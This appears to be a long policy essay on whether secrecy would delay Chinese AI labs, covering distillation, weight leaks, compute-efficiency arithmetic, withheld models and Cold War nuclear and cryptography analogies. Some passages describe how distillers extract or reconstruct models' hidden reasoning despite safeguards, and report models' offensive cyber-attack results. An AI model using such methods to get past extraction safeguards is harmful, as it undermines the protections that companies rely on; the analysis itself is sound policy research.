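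The Chinese labs may have had plenty of training material. DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples totaled about 4 billion tokens. If we guess that each exchange with Claude averaged 10,000 tokens, ten million exchanges would total 100 billion, but the 150,000 that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would total only 1.5 billion.

Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as saying that distillation was clearly part of the reason for China's rapid progress. Lambert accepts that Chinese labs use distillation but considers it a minor factor in Kimi K3. After pre-training, labs now show a model worked examples and then use reinforcement learning. He argues that Claude's outputs make excellent worked examples, but that reinforcement learning has become the more important stage, and there the model must learn from its own attempts.

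Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that distillation becomes more valuable as reinforcement learning grows, because a strong American model can grade the follower's attempts. Lambert replied that a large training run involves millions of attempts, perhaps 20–40 million in one recent American example. Having a leading model grade them all would be very expensive and probably too slow. He estimated that distillation gains a lab "a few months on a specific domain".

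Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers, which partly supports Thompson. The 150,000 exchanges Anthropic counted would cover less than 1% of a run of 20 million attempts, which supports Lambert. But DeepSeek might have used those grades to train a cheaper grader of its own. Anthropic also said that distillers use Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and Lambert himself considers hard, reliable tasks one of the scarcest ingredients. The number of exchanges may therefore understate their value.

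Lambert and Brand also argued that if distillation were enough to explain China's success, many more labs would have caught up with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, since anyone can train on those models' outputs. Experiments also have not established that a stronger teacher model produces a better student. Lambert said that the best open collection of worked reasoning examples still came from QwQ-32B, by then an old model, and that attempts to improve on the collection with a stronger model had failed.

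Moonshot's explanation for K3 could be true even if the lab also did some distillation, because a better architecture makes pre-training more efficient, while Claude's outputs would help after pre-training. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

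A better test came when American companies made distillation harder. An anonymous source told Reuters that Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for GLM-5.5 partly because safeguards had become more effective (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), the same investigation found that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. These accounts suggest that distillation was saving both labs time. They also show that a follower can switch to other companies' models when one or two companies shut it out.

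Classifying training methods would not stop distillation, because rivals learn from a model's outputs, which companies sell to their customers. American companies can make distillation harder by checking customers and hiding their models' reasoning, neither of which requires a secrecy law. To stop it entirely, every company would have to keep its best models from the public, since rivals could learn from a single company's public model.

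### Theft

A thief who stole a trained model's weights could catch up almost at once, while one who stole code or notes would still have to train a model.

The best-known case is of the slower kind. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, for stealing AI trade secrets. Ding is the employee in Aschenbrenner's example who moved files out through a notes application. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he shared the secrets with two Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The case shows that an insider could take valuable material from a company with a large security department, but it does not show that a rival model improved as a result.

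Weights have leaked too. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, somebody posted the weights online. In January 2024, an employee at a customer of Mistral, a French AI company, leaked one of Mistral's older models. Both leaks came from people outside the companies who had legitimate access, and neither model was at the frontier.

No lab is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model from a competitor. The lags are some indirect evidence that Chinese companies have not released a stolen model under another name. A stolen model should have matched an American one within weeks, and no Chinese model has matched a leading one that quickly across a broad set of tests. An intelligence service could still have stolen a model and kept its copy secret. Rivals could also have stolen methods, which would be hard to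 distinguish from their own discoveries.

Theft is the route that classification is designed to close, though companies can adopt some of its protections themselves. The amount of successful theft is unknown, so it is also unclear how much stopping it would delay rivals.

### Own research and falling compute needs

A follower cut off from every leader would still progress. Pilz and colleagues explain why with a simple model, in which a lab's money buys compute and compute buys performance:

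b = h(i), p = a(b), so p = a(h(i))

Here i is the investment in dollars, b the number of operations it buys, and p the performance of the resulting model. The function h improves as chips get cheaper, and the function a improves as researchers find more efficient training methods.

These improvements reduce the cost of a given performance each year, so more labs can afford it (the *access effect*), and they also increase the performance that a given budget buys (the *performance effect*). Suppose a capability requires performance that nobody can yet afford. As efficiency improves, the largest investor reaches it first, then a medium-sized company, and eventually an individual. By the time the medium-sized company reaches it, the same improvements have taken the largest investor further ahead.

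Pilz and colleagues note that a rival can catch up if performance hits a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute barely helps with that task. Scores on competition mathematics benchmarks may now be close to such a ceiling, but general capability is not.

The access effect also gives a waiting time. Suppose a leader used an amount of compute C to reach some capability, and the compute needed for it falls by a factor f each year. After t years, a lab needs only C/fᵗ. A rival with C/10 can therefore match the capability when fᵗ = 10, or after

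t = ln 10 / ln f years

At f = 3, this is 2.3026 / 1.0986 = 2.1 years, or 25 months.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait with fixed compute | Wait if both labs double their compute every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 months | 12 months |
| 3-fold | 25 months | 11 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 9 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 7 months |

Some evidence supports the lowest rate. Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 used compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. The compute needed for one image-recognition task halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, which is also about a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency a year. Aschenbrenner's figure of half an order of magnitude a year is slightly over threefold. The two higher rates show how much the answer depends on this assumption.

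If a rival's compute stays fixed, even the 16-fold rate gives a longer wait than the four to eight months by which the best Chinese and open-weight models usually trailed in 2026. Compute needs would have to fall 100-fold a year to shorten the wait to six months. At the threefold rate, six months of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of only 1.7, so the rival would need another sixfold saving to catch up in that time.

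Growth in compute accounts for part of that. A follower has to match the compute the leader used for the older model, which is less than the leader uses now. The compute behind the largest models had doubled about every six months since 2010, according to figures that Pilz and colleagues cite. If both labs keep to that pace, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute today has a fifth of what the leader had six months ago. It then has to reduce the compute it needs about threefold by other means, which is roughly the saving Ho thinks distillation might provide. The observed lags are therefore not hard to explain, even if the compute gap really is tenfold.

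The calculation leaves out several things that could lengthen the wait. Leading labs keep many of their efficiency improvements secret, and rivals must rediscover them, but the calculation assumes that every improvement is available to everyone. It also excludes the months that a training run takes. Some improvements save more compute in larger runs, so they benefit the leader most. Ho gives the Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, as an example.

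Other omissions make the wait look longer than it is. A company's total compute includes what it uses to serve customers and run experiments, so a lab with a tenth of that total may still be able to do a training run more than a tenth the size of the company's largest. Progress also comes in jumps that need little compute, such as reasoning. DeepSeek came close to o1 after four months with perhaps a tenth of the training compute.

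Classification could make the rival's f smaller than the leader's by keeping the leader's discoveries secret, but the rival would still have its own discoveries and everything published elsewhere.

### Can these routes make up for a tenfold compute gap?

Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI's advantage was even larger. Ho doubts that followers can overcome a gap of this size. He sees no reason why labs with less compute should discover better methods faster, since testing ideas takes compute and the richest companies can pay for the best researchers. Leaders and followers both benefit from copying methods. Distillation favours followers, but he thinks it probably reduces the compute they need by less than the factor of ten required to catch up.

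He also points out that two of the followers, MiniMax and Z.ai, still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They would not need to if they could simply copy finished methods. A steady lag of several months is consistent with his claim that these labs probably cannot compete on equal terms at the frontier.

Three months later, Lambert disagreed, based on Kimi K3. He ranked it third in the world, behind the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of those from Google and Meta, which have far more money than Moonshot. He concluded that Chinese labs get more capability out of each dollar and might take the lead. They have fewer customers to serve, so they can use more of their compute for training. They also mostly try to catch up, which costs less than inventing the next method.

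The comparison with Google and Meta shows that a company can waste a compute advantage, but not that Moonshot could beat a company that uses its compute well. Catching up is also cheap only while somebody else is ahead. Lambert also believed that Chinese labs had obtained much more compute in the previous six to nine months, through smuggled chips and chips rented in countries such as Malaysia. K3 may therefore show that the compute gap had narrowed rather than that Moonshot had overcome it.

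New American rules may help distinguish the two explanations. Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department has required licences for some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is the equivalent of about 750 H100s, according to Boursorama. Moonshot relies heavily on such centres. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that losing them all could stretch the gap between its major releases from the usual six months to a year or more, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027.

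A change like that would lengthen the average lag by about three months, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release day as the last. The newest model is three months old on average when releases come every six months, and six months old when they come every twelve.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expects the gap to widen in the near term, mainly because limits on rented compute would hold back the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. Chinese developers are adapting their training to Huawei's chips. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether those chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, restricting Nvidia's chips will do less to slow Chinese labs.

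## Has secrecy by the labs themselves lengthened the lag?

The leading American labs already keep most of their methods secret, and in 2026 they have also kept some of their best models off the market. Although they did most of this without any legal order, it is the nearest thing to a trial of classification.

### Secret methods

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its sources of training text and the compute used to train it. The company's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left all of this out, citing competition and safety.

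Google DeepMind kept publishing for longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the lab had tightened its vetting of papers (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI (quoted in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). One researcher there said they could not imagine the lab releasing the Transformer papers today. Google published that architecture in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

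The lag did not grow after either change. Meta took almost two years to release OPT-175B, its imitation of the openly described GPT-3. A Chinese model passed GPT-4, whose details were secret, after 14 months, and DeepSeek matched o1-preview in 4 to 8.5 months, depending on the measure. After the DeepMind report, the best Chinese model's lag on the ECI rose from 3.3 months in July 2025 to 7.5 in December, then fell to 4.4 by the following July. The fall makes it less likely that the rise was a delayed effect of the embargo.

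Short lags don't show that secrecy failed. Over the same years, Chinese labs and Meta began to train large models in earnest. They gained experienced staff and more compute, and they had better American models to distil. Labs may also have become secretive because rivals were getting close, in which case short lags and secrecy would appear together even if secrecy slowed rivals down.

The diffusion model from *Agreements Have a Clock* shows how completely such changes can hide an effect. There the follower gains a + δG points a month, from its own research and from diffusion. If the leader gains L, the gap stops changing when the two move at the same speed:

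a + δG = L, so G = (L − a) / δ and lag = G / L

With the earlier example's numbers (L = 1.17, a = 0.23, δ = 11.7%), the gap settles at 8 points and the lag at 6.9 months. The other rows change δ, a or both:

| Situation | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| Secrecy cuts diffusion by a quarter | 10.7 | 9.1 |
| The follower doubles its own research | 6.0 | 5.1 |
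| Both happen | 8.0 | 6.9 |

In the last case, the lag would have been almost two months shorter without secrecy, but an observer sees no change in the lag and may conclude that secrecy is useless.

GPT-4's year at the top of the ECI is the best evidence that keeping methods secret lengthens the lag. But few companies could then afford to train a model that large, which may also explain its lead, and rivals caught up with o1 much sooner even though its method was about as secret. A six-month embargo on papers also looks short compared with the year and a half that one published idea took to reach Kimi K3. The embargo would have extended that to two years at most, and only if no academic had published the same idea in the meantime.

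### Hidden reasoning

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought partly to stop rivals from training on it, and labs have since strengthened such protections. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards cut the amount of data distillers harvest by 90–99%. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

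Both figures come from the companies and measure what rivals can collect, not how long they are delayed. Rivals can also get around the safeguards. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions. In programming, much of what a rival wants stays visible because the model edits files and runs tests on the customer's machine. A rival can copy those actions, check the resulting code automatically and then do its own reinforcement learning.

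Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested in late November that the Chinese lag could grow to about nine months, from between three and six. If it does, hidden reasoning will be only part of the cause, because the United States also restricted rented chips in the same season. The article also reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that somewhat lowered Chinese models' relative standing.

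### A model kept off the market

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. It gave a few dozen organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Google among the members. The programme thus included one of Anthropic's competitors, Google, but not OpenAI.

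Mythos was a large advance in cybersecurity. In AISI's tests, it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and placed Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend. According to American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Mythos had found almost 300 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, compared with about 30 for its predecessor.

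Rivals therefore knew what the model could do but had little chance to train on its outputs. A small group may have got into the model without permission on the day Anthropic announced it, but the source is an unattributed article on longform.social, which is weak evidence. The restriction was also short-lived. On 9 June, about two months after the announcement, Anthropic released the related Claude Fable 5 to the public. Moonshot released Kimi K3 five weeks later, so it had at least some time to learn from Fable 5.

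### One simulated attack, from April to July

AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, gives a common yardstick for what happened next.

| Result published | Model | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 3 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and it completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that the newer version of Mythos Preview also solved a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

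OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, although the Council on Foreign Relations had relayed a report that OpenAI was about six months behind. AISI took GPT-5.5's results as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI could hardly have built the model in response to the announcement. It must already have been working towards the same capability, and withholding Mythos Preview could not have slowed that work.

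Moonshot needed about three months. It released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and a week later AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), published a joint preliminary evaluation of the model. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The best two publicly released American models finished in six and seven of their ten attempts.

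The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. Their simulation has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers planted. One success in ten attempts is also consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

Kimi K3 did far worse at developing exploits (working attacks on known flaws), which the institutes tested with the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench. Models earn credit for each stage, from crashing the software to making it run any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 reached the final stage for none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models reached it for 20 on average. Chance cannot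 explain that difference, since zero successes in 41 makes a true success rate above about 7% unlikely.

The comparison has limits. The institutes could run only a selection of tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and its overall cybersecurity score rests on ExploitBench alone. As in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, the American models ran without their outer safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

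Kimi K3 could finish a whole network attack but not one full exploit. This may be because the planted route rewards patience with familiar techniques, while a modern browser engine requires more invention. The Decoder's headline offers distillation as a possible explanation. Moonshot could not buy Mythos Preview's outputs, and American companies try to block requests for exploits on the models they do sell, so Moonshot had few good examples of this skill to copy. If that is the reason, withholding Mythos Preview lengthened the lag in the skill that most worried Anthropic.

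Any extra delay from secrecy was probably short, since GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks by the end of October. But those fixes show where the flaw is, which makes an attack easier to write, and the model still trailed on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

American models had also improved. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a harder network with stronger security and no planted route. Both models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that competed with Kimi K3 in the summer, never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to solve a test that had taken five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI has not reported a Chinese model's result on this network.

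### Amodei's estimate

In May, Amodei said that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind Anthropic. American Banker reported that he put other AI companies about three months behind, while Info-Tech Research Group reported his estimate for other American labs as one to three months. He presented this as roughly the time available to fix the flaws Mythos had found.

Amodei's estimate was about the most dangerous cybersecurity skills, but Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* treated Kimi K3 as a challenge to it because the model rivalled Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks ten weeks later. The estimate was too long if one complete attack on The Last Ones counts as catching up. By the average number of steps completed, however, Kimi K3 had not yet reached even the first version of Mythos Preview, and it was far behind in exploit development.

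Counted from the April announcement, his range runs from October 2026 to April 2027. As of early December, no Chinese lab is publicly known to have matched Mythos Preview in cybersecurity, so part of the lower half of the range has already passed. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Tang Jie, co-founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, predicted in June that China would have an equal model before the end of the year. 80,000 Hours still expected one "within months" in *China's AI runs on American chips*, written in late 2026.

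Amodei sells the model in question and wanted companies to make their repairs quickly, but the evidence so far supports what he said about China. He was less accurate about OpenAI, which was at most weeks behind by AISI's measure.

### The hidden lead

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but did not hide it, since it announced the model and AISI published the scores. A lab can also have a stronger model than any it has announced. Its lead is then longer than public comparisons show, and the difference is its *hidden lead*.

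ChinaTalk estimates that unreleased models add about two months to American labs' lead over Chinese ones, on top of Epoch AI's average of seven. The figure is the author's own judgment, based on the observation that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes Tang, speaking from the Chinese side, as saying the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies have many unreleased models. Neither Tang nor ChinaTalk's author could see those models, and a lab that wants more chips has a reason to stress how far behind it is.

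Several cases from 2026 support them. If Cloutier and colleagues are right about when Anthropic finished training Mythos, the company held that capability for nearly two months before telling anyone and for 114 days before selling Fable 5. AISI estimated in February that the length of cybersecurity task a model can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a 114-day delay conceals a 1.7-fold increase in task length. Anthropic also improved Mythos Preview after announcing it, and outsiders learned of the stronger version only because AISI tested it.

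The June export controls caused another delay for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Axios reported that officials were still debating how best to release them. Axios reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic also had stronger unreleased models, though no public test shows how much stronger they are.

Withholding models can shrink the published lag while the true lag stays the same or grows. Suppose a Chinese lab trails an American lab by seven months and both release models as soon as they finish them. If the American lab then holds each model back for six months, the gap between release dates shrinks to one month, though the Chinese lab is working no faster. The Chinese lab may even fall further behind, because it now has only older outputs to learn from. ChinaTalk argues for this reason that longer release delays would probably preserve the true American lead and might widen it. The argument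 depends on how much of Chinese progress comes from following American models, and it applies less to a lab that could have made the advance by itself.

### How a state's secrecy would differ

Companies have hidden their methods for more than three years, and the lag has not visibly lengthened. A state could hide them better by requiring security clearances and threatening leakers with prison. These measures would matter most if leaks explain much of the rivals' progress, which nobody has shown. They would not have stopped a lab already working towards the same result, as OpenAI was when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

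The larger difference is that a government could ban sales. Anthropic kept Mythos-level capability from the public for about two months, and OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 for most of that time. A company that holds back alone gives up revenue while its competitors' customers, including distillers, get something similar. A government could bind every American lab at once, for as long as it liked. It could also forbid labs from announcing a new capability, as Anthropic did voluntarily, which let every rival know that the capability was within reach. No lab has tried withholding on that scale, so 2026 provides little evidence of how long it would delay a Chinese rival that had no outputs to copy and hadn't heard that the capability existed.

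## How long did secrets hold in weapons programs and cryptography?

The Soviet Union took 49 months to match the first American atomic bomb. In other Cold War races, the second country caught up in less than four months or took five years. One code-breaking technique went unpublished for 16 years.

| Achievement | First | Next | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, tested | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 |
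| | | Britain, October 1952 | 87 |
| | | France, February 1960 | 175 |
| | | China, October 1964 | 231 |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, tested | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 37 |
| Intercontinental missile, long test flight | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | Just under 4 |
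| Human in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads, deployed | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 60 |
| Idea of public-key cryptography | GCHQ, January 1970 | Stanford, November 1976 | 82 |
| Working public-key cipher | GCHQ, November 1973 | MIT, April 1977 | 41 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA, by 1974 | Two Israeli academics, 1990 | About 190 |

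The best-known list of this kind is in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. His table gives dates only to the year, and several entries depend on what counts as success. For example, it puts the United States first with intercontinental missiles, in 1959, and the Soviet Union second, in 1960, which are roughly the years the missiles entered service. But the Soviet Union was ahead in test flights, as its R-7 flew thousands of kilometres 15 months before an American Atlas first covered its full range.

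Bostrom also gave 1961 as the date of human spaceflight for both countries, but the American flight that May was suborbital. The first American orbited the Earth ten months after Yuri Gagarin. For multiple warheads, Bostrom used deployment dates, which give the same five-year gap as the first flight tests in 1968 and 1973. He dated the Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1953 and noted a later design from 1955. Which of the two dates is right is still disputed.

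### Why the Soviet bomb took four years

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms, and it needs several kilograms of fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Neither occurs naturally in usable form. A country has to mine uranium and build either reactors to turn some of it into plutonium or large plants to separate out the rare isotope that fissions easily.

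The Soviet atomic bomb project was still small in May 1945. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the leading historian of the project, said that its managers asked that month for only 400 more people for their main laboratory. Stalin turned the project into a crash programme on 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima. The 49-month lag is therefore almost exactly the time the Soviet Union took to turn a small research effort into a nuclear industry and a bomb.

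That was also about how long the Americans had needed, as the physicist Rudolf Peierls, whose calculations had helped start the British bomb project, pointed out in his 1995 review of Holloway's book in *The New York Review of Books*. The historian Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, puts the Manhattan Project (the American wartime programme) at three and a half years and notes that no country has since built a bomb faster. The later countries were no faster even though they all knew that a bomb was possible and several had help with the design.

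Uranium was the Soviet bomb project's first obstacle. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had secured 97% of the world's known supply, according to Gordin, and in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its own. Soviet physicists searching occupied Germany found about 100 tons of uranium oxide. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, estimated that this find alone saved a year on the first experimental reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. By 1951 the Soviet project employed more than 600,000 people, and by Holloway's figures about half of them were looking for uranium or mining it.

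The Soviet experimental reactor started in December 1946, four years after the first American one. A reactor for producing plutonium started in June 1948, and the bomb was tested 14 months later. American officials thought this alarmingly fast, although Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb for 1947.

### What the spies saved

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Kurchatov and his chief designer decided to copy it because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's research, gives a best estimate that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists has cited estimates that the intelligence saved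 about two years.

Wellerstein (2015), a historian of nuclear secrecy, doubts in *Why spy?* that anyone can quantify how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb program. Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen information and repeated the work themselves. Most of the labour in making a bomb goes into producing the fissile material, and although spies provided some help with this, the Soviets had to work out most of the process on their own.

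Even if plutonium was the bottleneck, a stolen bomb design could save two years, partly because Soviet physicists had no plutonium and could not yet measure a property that limits which kind of bomb works. Some plutonium atoms split spontaneously, and the stray neutrons would ruin the simplest kind of bomb, in which a gun fires one piece of fissile material into another. A plutonium bomb has to use implosion, in which carefully shaped explosives squeeze a ball of metal from all sides. Los Alamos discovered the neutron problem in 1944 and needed about a year to get implosion working. Fuchs told the Soviet physicists about the problem before they had built a reactor.

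Without him, the Soviets might not have found out until their own plutonium arrived, and might have started work on implosion only then. Their other option was an enriched-uranium gun bomb, but Holloway says Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. That makes 1951 a plausible date for a Soviet bomb without spies. Perfect protection of the design would then have lengthened the lag from 49 months to between 65 and 90, an increase of a third to four-fifths.

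Britain's bomb program suggests that money and priority mattered more than knowing the design. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, so their government started with much of the knowledge that Fuchs stole for the Soviet Union, although the United States stopped sharing secrets after the war. Britain still tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union did. It had decided to build one only in 1947 and spent far less on it than the Soviet Union spent on its own.

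### The secrets that silence gave away

Soviet physicists had also made a good start before there were any bomb secrets to steal. By 1941, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that an explosive chain reaction would need about ten kilograms of uranium, using a method Peierls had published. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes teams in many countries that knew in advance how much the technology might matter.

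The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics, concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942. The letter's influence is unclear because intelligence from Britain arrived around the same time. If AI labs suddenly stopped publishing, that would be a similar signal, though a weaker one because they already publish so little.

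After the war, many scientists argued that the only real secret had been that a bomb could work, and that Hiroshima had given it away. According to Wellerstein, Groves and other well-informed generals would have replied that a rival has to reinvent a great many industrial tricks, and that keeping them secret delays the rival's bomb and makes it more expensive, even if secrecy cannot prevent it. Estimates that espionage saved about two years support Groves, since that is a long time in a confrontation between great powers.

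Groves was much worse at predicting the total delay. In November 1945 he told the Senate that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if it worked in complete secrecy. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, writing in 1946, estimated five. In September 1948 the CIA thought the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Gordin finds that the people with the most secret information tended to give the longest estimates. Groves knew about his uranium monopoly and the difficulty of the engineering, and both did slow the Soviet project. But he did not allow for how ruthlessly Stalin would direct an impoverished country's labour and materials into it, and he seems to have ignored the spies. Uranium also turned out to be fairly common once people had a reason to look for it.

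### The hydrogen bomb

By the early 1950s both countries could make fissile material, but they still needed a working design for a much larger bomb. A hydrogen bomb gets some of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atoms. In the two-stage design, radiation from a fission bomb at one end of a heavy case compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel at the other end until the fuel ignites. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked this out at Los Alamos in early 1951.

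On 12 August 1953, nine months after the first American two-stage test, the Soviet Union exploded the Sloika, a bomb with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel inside a shell of ordinary explosives. It was 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, but American experts denied that it was a true hydrogen bomb because, unlike the two-stage design, it could not yield much more than a megaton (a million tons of TNT) and still fit in an aircraft.

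*The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) shows that the case against the Sloika is weaker than it sounds. Fission produced about 80% of the energy in both the Sloika and the American device. The Sloika could be dropped from an aircraft, whereas the American device weighed some 80 tons and needed refrigeration equipment. The lag was nine months at most if measured by when the Soviet Union had a usable bomb that relied on fusion, which is what a military planner would ask. The later Soviet test is the right one for measuring how long the two-stage idea stayed secret, and it gives a lag of three years.

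Most of those three years went into having the idea. Teller and Ulam wrote theirs up in March 1951 and the United States tested it 20 months later. The earliest Soviet record that Wellerstein and Geist found is a memo by Zeldovich and Andrei Sakharov from January 1954, 34 months after the American report. The Soviet test followed in 22 months. So the two countries built the device at nearly the same speed once they knew what to build:

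lag = delay in having the idea + follower's building time − leader's building time ≈ 34 + 22 − 20 = 36 months

The remaining month is rounding.

Whether the Soviet designers had help is disputed. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, argued that the first American test revealed the secret, because its radioactive debris showed that the fuel had been strongly compressed. Bethe told them that a competent group could have inferred this from the fallout, and that the Soviet Union would then have needed about three years. They also found that Britain had learned the key to the design from debris of the 1955 Soviet test that the United States had supplied.

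Later evidence goes against them on the Soviet case. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Soviet leaders were not sure that the 1952 test had been thermonuclear. Soviet aircraft collected debris from American tests in the spring of 1954, but the scientists did not work out the design from it, and the Zeldovich and Sakharov memo predates those tests. Just before their own test in November 1955, the designers wrote to the party leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had used the same principle, which they would have known if they had taken it from American fallout or an American file.

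Fuchs had passed on an earlier design for the hydrogen bomb, and Bethe wrote in 1952 that every important point of it had been wrong. Teller thought Bethe exaggerated how different the later design was, but Wellerstein and Geist also judge that the stolen material had limited value. Stolen research is of little use to a rival if it predates the leader's breakthrough.

A public announcement may have done more to speed up the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme. Soviet physicists recommended the programme in the summer of 1949, but Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the nuclear project, did nothing. On 31 January 1950 President Harry Truman announced that the United States would build a hydrogen bomb. Beria asked for draft orders at once, and Stalin signed them within a month.

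### Two secrets without a factory

Cryptography shows how long secrecy can protect an idea that a rival could use with pencil, paper and a computer. Until the 1970s, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. *Public-key cryptography* removes that need. The recipient publishes one key, which anybody can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it.

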